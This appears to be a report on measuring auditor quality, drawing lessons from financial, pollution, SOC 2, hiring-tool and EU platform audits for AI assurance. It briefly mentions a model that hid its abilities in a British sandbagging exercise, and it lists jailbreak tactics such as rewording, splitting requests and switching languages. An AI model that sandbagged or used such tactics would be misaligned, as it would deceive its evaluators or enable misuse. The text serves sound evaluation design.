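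The PCAOB has become weaker. The House of Representatives voted in 2025 to abolish it, though the Senate removed the proposal. The SEC has since replaced all but one member of the PCAOB's board. According to Canadian Accountant, the PCAOB's budget fell by 9 per cent in a year and its staff by about 5 per cent. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* counts 37 enforcement actions in 2025, down from 51 in 2024.

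A more favourable explanation is that the old inspectors may have been too strict, in which case a lower rate could be more accurate. Audit firms have argued privately that the earlier rise in deficiencies came partly from inspectors flagging minor errors that they would once have let pass, according to a news story republished by CAalley, a website for Indian accountants. In December 2025 the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, called reform of the inspection process overdue, and in July 2026 the PCAOB appointed members to a council that will advise on modernising it.

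Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, because nobody publishes a measure of how strict the inspectors are. A regulator could produce one by giving its current inspectors a few files that their predecessors had already marked, with the names and dates removed. If the current inspectors found far fewer faults in the same files, that would show the standard had changed.

### Does inspection make audits better?

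Several studies suggest that inspecting auditors improves their work. Some countries refused to let the PCAOB inspect their auditors, even those whose clients had shares listed in the United States. In a 2016 study, Phillip Lamoreaux compared these auditors with foreign auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect. The two groups behaved similarly before inspections began. Afterwards, the auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might go out of business and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' internal controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. Countries that refused inspections may have differed in other ways, but because the two groups were similar beforehand, those differences are less likely to explain the results.

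Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox (2017) studied how audit firms responded when inspectors criticised their audits of internal controls. Firms with more deficiencies later gave more clients an adverse opinion on their controls. They also gave more adverse opinions to clients whose accounts were misstated at the time, which suggests that they were detecting more real problems as well as becoming more cautious. Their fees rose, as you would expect if they were doing more work.

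Daniel Aobdia has used the PCAOB's confidential data on individual audits. In a 2018 paper, he found that after a serious inspection finding, auditors put more effort into the client concerned and into other clients of the same partner and office. This matters because inspectors see so few audits. In 2019 he compared inspection findings with 15 measures of audit quality that researchers use. Only a few, including whether the client later had to restate its accounts, consistently tracked the findings. Inspectors therefore seem to identify real differences in audit quality, although most of the usual measures capture them badly.

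Inspection also seems to drive out some poor auditors. DeFond and Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 small audit firms left the market after Congress created the new regime, and that they tended to be worse than the firms that stayed. But none of these studies gives a detection rate, since nobody has a complete list of the errors in companies' accounts.

### Paperwork and substance

A common criticism is that inspection rewards good documentation more than good auditing. Under PCAOB standards, auditors can't prove they carried out a procedure merely by saying so if the file contains no record of it. A careful auditor with an untidy file may therefore do worse than a mediocre one who records everything. The accounting profession also objects to treating inspection results as grades. *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), published by the Center for Audit Quality, an industry body, says the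 reports are not meant to be a comprehensive assessment.

There are good replies to this criticism. A reader has no reason to rely on work that left no evidence, and a supervisor needs the file to catch a junior colleague's mistakes. DeFond and Lennox also measured changes in auditors' opinions, which better filing alone would not produce. The criticism is still serious for AI auditing because its methods are so unsettled. A file might perfectly document a test that could never have revealed the fault, and an inspector who only compared the file with the auditor's plan would find nothing wrong.

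Auditors can also improve a file once they know inspectors will read it. KPMG had done badly in PCAOB inspections, and in 2015 it hired a PCAOB employee who brought a confidential list of KPMG audits due for inspection. Other PCAOB employees passed on more lists over the next two years. In 2016, senior KPMG staff used one of the lists to organise a secret review of audits chosen for inspection. The firm had already issued its opinions but still had time to finalise the files, so it could strengthen the paperwork and even do work the auditors had left out. In 2019 it agreed to pay the SEC $50 million over the leaks and over cheating in internal exams.

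KPMG took these risks because knowing which files the inspectors would read was so valuable. Any auditor that is told in advance which files will be inspected gets the same advantage legally. At the time, auditors had 45 days after issuing an opinion to complete the file. In 2024 the PCAOB adopted a limit of 14 days. An AI auditor could eliminate this delay by sending the regulator a cryptographic hash of its completed file when it signs the report. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and it changes if anyone edits them. It can't show that the contents are true, but it would reveal work added later.

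### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Inspectors who repeat a measurement are much harder to fool with a fabricated one than inspectors who only read the file. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested this in Gujarat, India, where a court had required highly polluting factories to hire an outside auditor each year. The auditors measured the pollution in a factory's waste water and chimney gases and sent their report to the state regulator.

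The system's rules included good safeguards. Each audit team needed four people with relevant degrees and had to renew its certificate every two years. A firm could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose its certificate for false reports. But the factory chose and paid its auditor. The average reported price of an audit was about 24,000 rupees (around $500), which was less than it cost to take the measurements at most factories, and some auditors had evidently not taken them.

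The researchers divided 473 factories at random into two groups. About half stayed in the existing system. For the rest, the researchers made three changes in the first year:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid every auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The auditors knew about these repeat measurements but not when they would happen.

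In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors for accuracy. The half whose readings were closest to the repeat measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the worst quarter 35,000.

Near the end of that year, the engineers measured factories in both groups. Under the old system, auditors had reported that 93 per cent of factories met the limit for particles in chimney gases, but 59 per cent of the engineers' readings were above it. The table compares the two groups.

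| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings just below the limit (75 to 100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' particle readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Extra readings, across all pollutants, that auditors reported as within the limit | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

The reforms therefore removed about 80 per cent of the false reports of compliance. Average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group about six months after the last audits. Limiting the influence of a few extremely dirty factories in the other group reduces this difference to between 0.11 and 0.14. Almost all the improvement was in water pollution.

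The share of factories' readings within the limits barely changed, because the dirtiest factories did most of the cleaning up. Honest audits changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the utilities in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where a reading was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70 per cent where it was over ten times the limit.

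### Separating honesty from competence

The Gujarat auditors' main problem was honesty. Some firms worked under the old and new rules at the same time, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new rules. They could measure pollution well when they had reason to. Random assignment and central payment removed the reward for pleasing the factory, and the higher fee paid for the effort, but none of these changes would have taught an incompetent auditor how to measure.

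Repeat measurements, by contrast, reveal a wrong reading whatever caused it. The pattern of errors then helps to identify the cause. An incompetent auditor's readings would probably be too high at some factories and too low at others. In Gujarat, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit, as one would expect if people were inventing acceptable numbers. An inspector of AI evaluators could look for similar clustering around the risk thresholds in developers' safety policies.

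The bonus formula was better suited to detecting dishonesty than incompetence. Duflo and colleagues subtracted the repeat reading from the auditor's reading for each pollutant and averaged the differences. An auditor who reported one pollutant much too high and another much too low could therefore get a nearly perfect score. A scheme for AI evaluators should average the size of the errors, ignoring direction, and report any overall bias separately.

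The experiment can't show how much each reform contributed, because the researchers introduced most of them together. Reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, but every auditor in the reformed group became eligible at the same time, so something else might have caused the increase. The researchers argue that the reforms support one another. Higher pay without checks, for instance, would probably have given dishonest auditors more money without making their reports more accurate.

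This design would need some changes for AI auditing. An auditor may spend months learning how a frontier developer works, so assigning a new one every year would waste much of that effort. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complicated work. The regulator would also have to choose at random from auditors with the right skills, and there may be only three. But the cost in Gujarat was modest, at roughly $1,300 per factory against a very tentative estimate of $7,300 in benefits.

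### Peer review and SOC 2 reports

Many companies that buy cloud software already rely on SOC 2 examinations, a kind of audit that resembles AI assurance. An accounting firm reports on a supplier's controls over security and sometimes other matters, such as privacy. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) publishes the criteria and is revising them. *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that the institute will take comments until 15 January 2027.

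Other accountants check this work through peer review, which takes place every three years according to AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025). The firm chooses its own reviewer, and AICPA (2026) advises firms on what to ask the candidates. Because firms choose them, reviewers have some of the same reasons to be lenient that auditors have. But they know the profession's standards and can read confidential files.

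The ratings are also generous. According to OSCPA, which administers some of these reviews, a firm fails only if every engagement the reviewer examined fell short of professional standards. If at least one was acceptable, the rating is "pass with deficiencies". A firm could do four out of five reviewed engagements badly and still not fail, so a buyer should ask for the reviewer's full report.

Software platforms now collect much of the evidence for SOC 2 examinations automatically, which has made it easier to do the work badly at scale. The AICPA says that some firms rely on these platforms without using enough judgement. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) describes a risk that firms will produce examinations with identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests for different clients. Each file could look reasonable alone, so reviewers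 often need to read more than one. If they suspect a problem, the AICPA now suggests that they take several files, often about five, from different partners and compare them with one another and with the previous year's reports.

A larger sample also makes ordinary faults easier to find. If 30 per cent of a firm's files are deficient, a reviewer who reads one file has a 30 per cent chance of seeing a deficient one. Reading five raises the chance to 83 per cent. The AICPA also has experts recheck some reviewers' conclusions.

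Peer reviews seem to have once influenced which audit firms clients chose. Gilles Hilary and Lennox (2005) found that audit firms gained clients after good reviews and lost them after bad ones. Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman (2010) found no similar effect from the PCAOB reports that replaced peer review for audits of listed companies. One possible reason is that the PCAOB gives no overall rating and keeps most of its criticism of firms' quality control private.

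### Adding repeated tests of AI agents

In October 2026 the AICPA announced an offering that adds technical testing to SOC 2. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that the AICPA's partner is the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI agents. A supplier gets a SOC 2 examination and certification against AIUC-1, AIUC's own standard. According to Schellman, one of the audit firms involved, AIUC tests the agent with thousands of attack scenarios based on real incidents and repeats its tests every quarter. The audit firm collects the other evidence and writes the report.

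Quarterly testing improves on an annual review of documents. If a supplier replaces the model behind its agent in March, a test in April could reveal that the new model leaks customers' data. AIUC may also have to pay when an agent it insures causes harm, which gives it a reason to test properly.

Zeltser, a cybersecurity specialist, points out that AIUC accredits the auditors itself, whereas an outside body oversees ISO/IEC 42001 auditors. The supplier also chooses its auditor and decides which agent to certify and which tools and data the certificate covers. A supplier could have a simple version of its agent certified, then sell customers a version that can access their payment systems.

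It would help if another organisation reran some of the tests each year and also tried a few attacks of its own, because repeating the tests won't reveal attacks that AIUC's scenarios leave out.

### What an AI audit file would need

An inspector checking an AI audit can often repeat the tests as well as read the file, which is called re-performance. Because a developer can keep an exact copy of a model, this should be easier than in Gujarat, where a factory's pollution could change between the two visits. The auditor has to record enough for someone else to repeat the work.

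| What the file should hold | What an inspector could check |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, with its system instructions, tools and safeguards | Whether the auditor tested the system that customers use |
| Every prompt and test task, and how the auditor chose them | Whether the tests covered the claimed risk |
| Settings, including randomness, text limits, number of attempts and the code that ran the test | Whether a limit or a software error lowered the score |
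| Complete transcripts and scores, with the instructions given to any AI judge | Whether each answer got the right score |
| Excluded results, with reasons and the time of each decision | Whether the auditor removed inconvenient results |
| Failed attempts, abandoned methods and crashed runs | How hard the auditor tried, and whether it reported only its best or most convenient result |
| Hours worked, computing budget, and any access the developer refused | Whether the conclusion was reasonable given the conditions |

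Checkers should pay special attention to the conversations an auditor excludes. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in 40 of 1,000 test conversations, or 4 per cent. The auditor removes 50 conversations as technical failures, and 35 of them happen to contain dangerous advice. The auditor then reports a rate of 5 in 950, or about 0.5 per cent. Every remaining transcript is genuine and every score is correct, so a checker could find the problem only from the list of exclusions.

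The auditor's file should record failed attempts, because an evaluator who reports that a model could not help with a cyberattack may have tried two prompts or two hundred. It should also include methods that worked briefly and then stopped, since these may point to an ability that better elicitation would bring out.

An inspector can start by rescoring a random sample of the saved transcripts. This would catch mistakes like the one in the joint government tests, where software misread the model's answers. Rerunning the same tests on the same model takes more work but can expose invented results and faulty equipment. The inspector has to design new tests to find out whether the auditor overlooked a fault.

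The results will rarely match exactly, because models' answers vary. If an auditor reports that 6 per cent of 200 attacks succeeded and the inspector gets 10 per cent on another 200, the difference could easily be chance. With 1,000 attacks each, the same gap would be more than three times its standard error, and the auditor would need to explain it.

A dishonest auditor could use an AI model to write convincing transcripts of tests that never took place. The inspector should therefore compare a sample of the transcripts with the developer's record of the requests its servers received. If the developer might be involved in the deception, the inspector should run the tests again.

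Re-performance also depends on the developer keeping the old model. Developers regularly withdraw models, and nobody can repeat an audit once the exact version is gone. A regulator could require developers to keep each audited version, and the software around it, for a few years. Some transcripts, such as those about biological weapons, are too dangerous to send around, so the inspector may have to work on the auditor's or developer's secure computers.

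### Judging auditors by what goes wrong later

A simpler method would be to wait and see which auditors' clients have accidents. This measures what people ultimately care about, and an auditor can't prepare for it by tidying its files. The US House draft uses a version of this method, since one of its grounds for revoking a licence is that a verified model turns out to lack acceptable safeguards.

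Checking finished work takes a very long time to distinguish a good auditor from a weak one. Suppose, as before, that 30 per cent of systems have a serious fault, that auditors raise false alarms on 5 per cent of sound systems, and that one missed fault in ten comes to light. An auditor who detects 80 per cent of faults will have a visible failure after about 0.8 per cent of clean reports, compared with 2.9 per cent for an auditor who detects only 10 per cent. A regulator that wanted an 80 per cent chance of identifying the weak auditor, and no more than about a 5 per cent chance of mistaking the good one for a weak one, would need roughly 240 clean reports from each. At 20 audits a year, that would take more than a decade, by which time the auditors' staff and methods would have changed. If every missed fault came to light, about 23 clean reports from each would be enough.

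The method is almost useless for catastrophes. An auditor might assess 50 models for their ability to help make biological weapons and never see an attack, however good or bad its work was. Comparing auditors this way would also mean waiting for enough of the disasters that audits are meant to prevent.

Incidents after an audit can be a misleading guide to the auditor's competence, even when there are many of them. More faults will come to light in a chatbot with 100 million users than in one with a thousand, so an auditor with popular clients may look worse than a less skilled rival. Developers differ in whether they publish their failures or hide them. The developer may also have changed the model after the audit, or connected it to a tool the auditor never saw.

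Small faults are more useful than serious ones for judging an auditor because they are more common. A regulator could count the faults that users, researchers or the developer find within a year of each audit, including only those that were in the audited version and within the audit's scope. It would then adjust for how many people used the system and how hard anyone looked for faults. This would show an auditor's skill sooner, though an auditor who finds many small faults may still miss a rare and serious one.

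After a serious incident, an inspector should reopen the audit file and test the preserved model to see whether the fault was there and whether a competent auditor would have found it. People tend to judge a decision more harshly once they know it turned out badly. The regulator could reduce this bias by giving reviewers the file along with several from audits that were not followed by an incident, without telling them which is which.

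## What does superficial AI assurance look like, and which checks would catch it?

Two laws have produced enough public audits of automated systems for outsiders to compare. New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of hiring tools, and the European Union's Digital Services Act requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms. Under both laws, researchers found auditors who had apparently followed the rules but whose reports could hardly have revealed important faults.

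### Hiring tools in New York

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use software to score or select job candidates in the city to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a summary of the results. The main result is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate for any group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.8. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 doesn't set a minimum.

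In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) found 116 of these audits in 44 reports published by early November 2024. In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8, so the auditors had not simply approved everything, but many of the figures meant little.

Auditors may use test data when there are too few records of real applicants, and 16 per cent of the reports relied on it. Some auditors had generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. For tools that give scores, the law requires auditors to compare the share of each group that scores above the median. If the scores are random, that share will be about half for every group, and the impact ratios will be close to 1 however biased the real tool is.

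Missing data was a more common problem. In 83 per cent of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 500 of 1,000 men and 450 of 1,000 women, which gives women an impact ratio of 0.9. Another 400 applicants did not state their sex. If all 400 were women and the tool rejected them all, the true ratio would be 0.64. If it selected them all, women would have done better than men. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits that gave the number of missing applicants. In the worst case, 70 per cent of the impact ratios would have been below 0.8. If the missing applicants belonged to the various groups in the same proportions as the rest, the figure was 28 per cent. The worst case is unlikely, as they acknowledge, but a reader who sees only "0.9" cannot tell how wide the range is.

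Some tables also gave a selection rate that did not match the numbers beside it. One auditor gave tools a "pass" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor failed a tool. The absence of failures is suspicious but doesn't prove the auditor was lenient, because an employer whose tool failed could stop using the tool and never publish the audit.

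An auditor could do everything the law requires and still miss most kinds of discrimination. *Null Compliance* (2024) calls the audits "disparate impact" studies because they measure only one type of bias, and only by race and gender. They do not have to cover age or disability. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules also let the auditor decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

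The city's own checks found very little of this. Its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and identified one problem. The New York State Comptroller's office then examined the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, their data and methods, and publication. (They write for DCI Consulting Group, which carries out bias audits under the law.)

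The Comptroller's 17 findings are potential violations, and the department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But if the Comptroller was right about all 17, the department had noticed no more than 6 per cent of the problems. Its reviewers had not used the department's own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The department has since promised to consult that office and review audits more thoroughly, but has not promised to investigate everything on the Comptroller's list.

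### Online platforms in Europe

The first audit reports under the Digital Services Act, covering 19 platforms and search engines, appeared at the end of 2024. *From regulation to reality*, an article in Compact by staff of the accounting firm KPMG, says the auditors gave 18 of the 19 an adverse or qualified opinion. The auditors were therefore willing to report that clients had broken the rules. But *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025), which covers most of the reports, found that few revealed many substantive breaches.

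In its audit of Facebook, EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions, including the duty to assess risks to society, because the European Commission was investigating the company and might have contrary evidence. Holznagel finds nothing in the Act that lets an auditor skip a provision for this reason, and an investigation seems a good reason to look harder.

For the provisions it did audit, EY used the wording of the law as its criterion, along with any definitions from Facebook's owner, Meta. Its contract excluded opinions on what the law means. The Act requires platforms to offer a feed that is not based on profiling, and campaigners had complained that Facebook's version did not stay switched on. Holznagel notes that EY did not mention this problem, a likely result of its approach. EY had perhaps never worked out what a real choice of feed would require.

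The three accounting firms that audited most of the social media platforms also declined to give an opinion on the design, operation or monitoring of the platforms' algorithms. This is a large exclusion because those algorithms determine what hundreds of millions of people see.

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared the reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The Act forbids platforms to target advertisements by profiling users when they are reasonably certain that those users are minors. EY stated that it had validated YouTube's sorting of adults and minors "with reasonable accuracy" but gave no method or figure. For Facebook, EY accepted the ages users had entered. Meta showed no advertisements to users it identified as minors, which is a strong protection, but a child who enters a false birth year counts as an adult.

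An auditor has good reason to test a platform's explanations of its own behaviour. Solarova and colleagues cite research in which TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34 per cent of the videos it showed to certain accounts that had never commented on anything.

Solarova and colleagues also found that an auditor's candour could hurt its client. KPMG admitted that it could not get enough evidence about every change to TikTok's recommendation system, and TikTok received a negative conclusion. YouTube received a positive one, although EY published no figures to support its claims. The researchers saw only the public reports, and the confidential annexes may contain better evidence. Still, a reader comparing the two public reports would probably trust EY's more, although KPMG's deserves more trust.

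FTI Consulting's audit of X was more ambitious. It applied readability tests to X's terms and conditions, examined X's risk assessments despite an open investigation, and documented many failings, though this may be partly because X complied less than its rivals. X then hired a new auditor, BDO, instead of working to implement FTI's recommendations, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). X may have had other reasons for switching, but other auditors will have noticed that the most critical firm lost its client.

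An audit can check procedures without being superficial. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, notes that financial auditors examine a bank's procedures for spotting suspicious activity without reviewing every transaction. They can rely on standards their profession has developed over decades, whereas platform auditors have few such standards. Chapman (2025), in *From Ambiguity to Accountability*, concludes that without clear standards, the value of platform audits depends on which firm does them and how it defines the key terms.

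### Audits of connected AI systems

An audit can assess a model well but the product that contains it poorly. Integration audits are supposed to address this by examining how the parts of a system work together, such as a hospital's records, a diagnostic model and the doctors who read its output. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* compares the AI literature on these audits with aviation, where an audit needs an independent outside auditor, a recognised standard, and tests at the level where the fault would occur. It finds that most of the AI audits had no independent auditor, and that fewer than 5 per cent of its 58 documents referred to an established standard.

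The documents generally met the third condition, because the reviewers had selected them for looking beyond the model. Even so, some based conclusions about a system on measurements of the model alone. One was described as an audit of systems for detecting skin cancer but reported only measures such as the model's sensitivity, the share of cancers it identifies. These measures would not reveal, for example, that a clinic's software was cropping the images before the model received them.

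The review mostly covers academic papers up to 2024, many of which only propose a method, so it is better evidence of how researchers think about integration audits than of what commercial firms sell.

### Signs of superficial work

The New York and European audits point to several signs of superficial work. Two more come from AI model testing: a single run of one benchmark, and weak elicitation.

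- The scope leaves out the main danger, as when an auditor tests a model but not the tools it can use.
- The auditor read policies and interviewed staff but did not test the system.
- The auditor accepted the developer's own results or definitions.
- The auditor ran one public benchmark once.
- The auditor put little effort into elicitation.
- The report gives results without a margin of error or an account of missing data.
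- The wording, sample sizes and tests match those in the auditor's reports on other clients.

None of these proves that an audit was bad. A narrow audit can be useful if the report makes its limits clear. Matching text can have an innocent cause. Solarova and colleagues found that EY's reports on Facebook and Instagram were nearly identical in their methods and conclusions, but Meta owns both platforms and they may share much of their software. In New York, Gerchick and colleagues found that bias audits from different employers contained many of the same results. DCI did all of these audits, and nearly all covered tools from one supplier, HireVue. The law allows auditors to pool data from several employers, which may explain the matches.

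The AICPA's warning about identical SOC 2 reports described a risk and made no finding against any particular firm. Two matching reports are a good reason to ask for the files, but they are not yet evidence of fraud.

### An invented case

Suppose a company sells a customer service chatbot and wants to reassure buyers that criminals can't use it to write scam emails. It hires an auditor for three days. The auditor reads the company's misuse policy, interviews four employees, and tries 50 published attack prompts once each. The chatbot refuses every time. In the report, the auditor concludes that the company has "effective safeguards" and mentions the 50 prompts in an appendix.

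The policy and the interviews add little, because staff who sincerely believe in the safeguards will give the same answers whether or not the safeguards work. The conclusion therefore depends on the 50 prompts. If the auditor drew them at random from a larger set, the highest success rate across that set that is still compatible with no successes, at 95 per cent confidence, is:

1 − 0.05^(1/50) = 5.8%

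If the true rate were that high, someone who sent a dozen prompts from the same set would have about an even chance of getting at least one scam email. The auditor would need to send 299 prompts without getting a scam email to show that the rate was below 1 per cent, and 2,995 to show that it was below 0.1 per cent.

The bigger problem is that the test does not show how the chatbot would cope with an attacker who keeps trying, and more prompts of the same kind would not fix that. Developers can read published lists of attacks too, and may have trained the chatbot to refuse those exact prompts. An attacker who gets a refusal can reword the request, split it into harmless-looking parts, switch to another language, or send it again. The auditor tried each prompt only once, so even one that works one time in ten had a 90 per cent chance of failing.

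If tests like this caught only one in ten systems with weak safeguards, a clean report would be almost worthless to a buyer, as in the first section's example.

The auditor could have used the three days better by first running the 50 prompts on an older model that they are known to defeat. If they had all failed there too, the auditor would have known that something was wrong with the set-up or the scoring. The auditor could then have spent a day or two attacking the chatbot, changing tactics after each refusal, and reported how long the first success took.

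The auditor could have written an honest report without doing any more work, though the company would probably have found it much less useful for selling chatbots. The auditor would have given the chatbot's version, the date and the number of attempts, and explained that up to about 6 per cent of similar prompts might succeed. The auditor would also have stated that they had not tried to adapt the attacks and so had no opinion on whether the safeguards would stop a determined criminal.

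### Which checks would catch these signs?

In the table, "yes" means a competent version of the check would usually expose the problem, "maybe" means it depends on the check's design, and "no" means the check would usually miss the problem. Entries marked (E) are supported by at least one documented case. The rest are inferences.

| Sign | Personal certificate | Accreditation | Proficiency test | Planted fault | File inspection | Re-performance |
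|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope | No | Maybe | No | Maybe | Yes (E) | No |
| Policies read, system not tested | No | No | No | Yes | Yes (E) | Maybe |
| Developer's results accepted | No | Maybe | No | Yes | Yes (E) | Yes (E) |
| One public benchmark, run once | Maybe | Maybe | Maybe | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |
| Weak elicitation | Maybe | No | Yes (E) | Yes (E) | Maybe | No |
| No statement of uncertainty | Maybe | Maybe | Maybe | No | Yes (E) | Maybe |
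| Template wording | No | Maybe | No | Maybe | Yes (E) | Maybe |

File inspection catches the most because most of these problems leave traces on paper. An inspector who opened the chatbot auditor's file would see within minutes that it recorded 50 single attempts and no adaptation. Much of the evidence comes from researchers who had only the published reports, so someone with the working papers should be able to find more. But the results depend heavily on the inspector. In New York, two public bodies read the same audits, and one found at least 17 times as many potential problems as the other.

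Weak elicitation is harder to see in a file. Fifty attempts in three days is obviously too few, but 5,000 unimaginative attempts can look very thorough. The inspector needs to know what a better tester would have achieved. A planted fault can provide this comparison, as it did when specialist auditors in the British sandbagging game recommended a model that was hiding its abilities. A proficiency test can also provide it if the test has a sound reference value. The joint government tests of Llama showed a difference in elicitation between the American and British institutes.

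Re-performance is most useful for catching results that an auditor should not have accepted. It exposed false pollution readings in Gujarat and should also work when an auditor has copied a developer's figures. It is less useful when the test itself was too weak, because sending the chatbot the same 50 prompts would probably produce refusals again.

Planted faults should also catch auditors who only read documents. An organiser could invent a company with excellent policies and give its chatbot an obvious flaw, such as revealing other customers' orders to anyone who asks. The organiser could also hand over test results that the chatbot's behaviour contradicts. The exercise would work best as a blind test.

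Certificates and accreditation catch the fewest signs of superficial assurance, mostly because they test what auditors know or how their firms are organised. An exam could still include a useful question about what zero successes in 50 attempts proves, and anyone who answers "effective safeguards" should fail. A correct answer would show that the candidate understands uncertainty, but not that they report it at work.

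Accreditation can catch some superficial assurance but not all of it, because its standards differ. An assessor should object if an accredited laboratory reports results without their uncertainty, but an auditor of management systems could follow the rules without sending the chatbot a single prompt.

### What can a reader learn from the report alone?

Most people who rely on an AI audit can't order an inspection or plant a fault, so they have to decide how much to trust the audit using only the published report, which may have parts removed.

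Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show readers how much confidence an audit can support. They regard the first as the best of current practice and recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI in general. At the lower levels, the auditor relies more heavily on information from the company and can mainly describe the properties of a particular system. The second level requires more access to confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader examination of risks across the company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company.

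The levels would be a clear improvement on the word "audit", which covers everything from a questionnaire to months inside a laboratory. But a reader can apply them only if the report explains what the auditor saw and took on trust. The levels also describe how much an auditor was in a position to find, not whether the auditor was good enough to find it. The chatbot auditor could have had full access to the company's records and staff and still tried only 50 prompts. And if auditors assign the levels themselves, weak auditors may choose a higher level than they deserve.

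*Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), an explainer from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil liberties group, refers to eight factors that outside assessment needs to be effective. A companion article, *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, sets them out. The article is written for people who design assessment policies, so it is less suited to marking an individual report. It warns that a badly designed system could miss the most consequential ways AI causes harm, neglect the harms that most affect people, or do more to protect AI companies than the public. It cites Local Law 144 as a law that was apparently too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

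A reader could check for the first two warnings by asking about scope. In the chatbot report, for instance, did the auditor consider whether the chatbot might reveal customers' addresses, or only whether it would write scams? The third is harder to judge from a report, because it depends on who chose the auditor, who set the scope and who could change the text. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Assessing AI* (2025) argues that impartial assessors need to be free from limits on what they investigate and how they describe their findings. A company's contract with its auditor would show whether the auditor had that freedom, but companies seldom publish these contracts.

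For bias audits, *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) offers a more practical list of nine disclosures. The list is based on cases in which the auditor had already calculated a figure that suggested the opposite conclusion from the published rate. One disclosure is the auditor's rule for leaving out small groups, since New York allows auditors to exclude any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. Another is how much the result changes when the auditor repeats the analysis from different random starting points. None of the nine requires new demographic data, so auditors have little excuse for leaving them out.

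The table applies questions drawn from these proposals to the invented chatbot report.

| Question | Answer in the chatbot report |
|---|---|
| Which version did the auditor test, and with which tools connected? | None given |
| Which of the company's claims did the auditor take on trust? | None given |
| What did the auditor try, and how many times? | 50 published prompts, once each |
| How high a failure rate could the test have missed? | None given, but the reader can calculate almost 6 per cent |
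| Who set the scope, and who could change the text? | None given |
| What would make the conclusion out of date? | None given |

A careful reader could therefore tell that this report does not justify its conclusion. Even if the auditor filled in every blank, they could still have left out inconvenient results or missed attacks that a better tester would have found. Complete answers make a report easier to challenge but don't show that the auditor was competent.

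The last question in the table is easy to overlook. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which their findings hold, and the findings to lapse automatically when those conditions change. Otherwise, if the chatbot company replaced its model a week after the audit, buyers could still read that the product's safeguards were effective, even though the audit covered only the old model.

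Readers could learn more by comparing many reports from the same auditor, which would reveal template wording and auditors who never fail anyone, but this is currently very laborious. Gerchick's team of six spent hundreds of hours finding and processing the New York audits, partly because the city kept no public collection. Some employers or auditors had erased old audits by posting new ones at the same web address. Gerchick and colleagues want enforcement agencies to keep every audit in a public archive, in a machine-readable format. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for independent studies of how good audits and auditors are. An archive would make those studies much cheaper, and researchers would not need a developer's permission to start.
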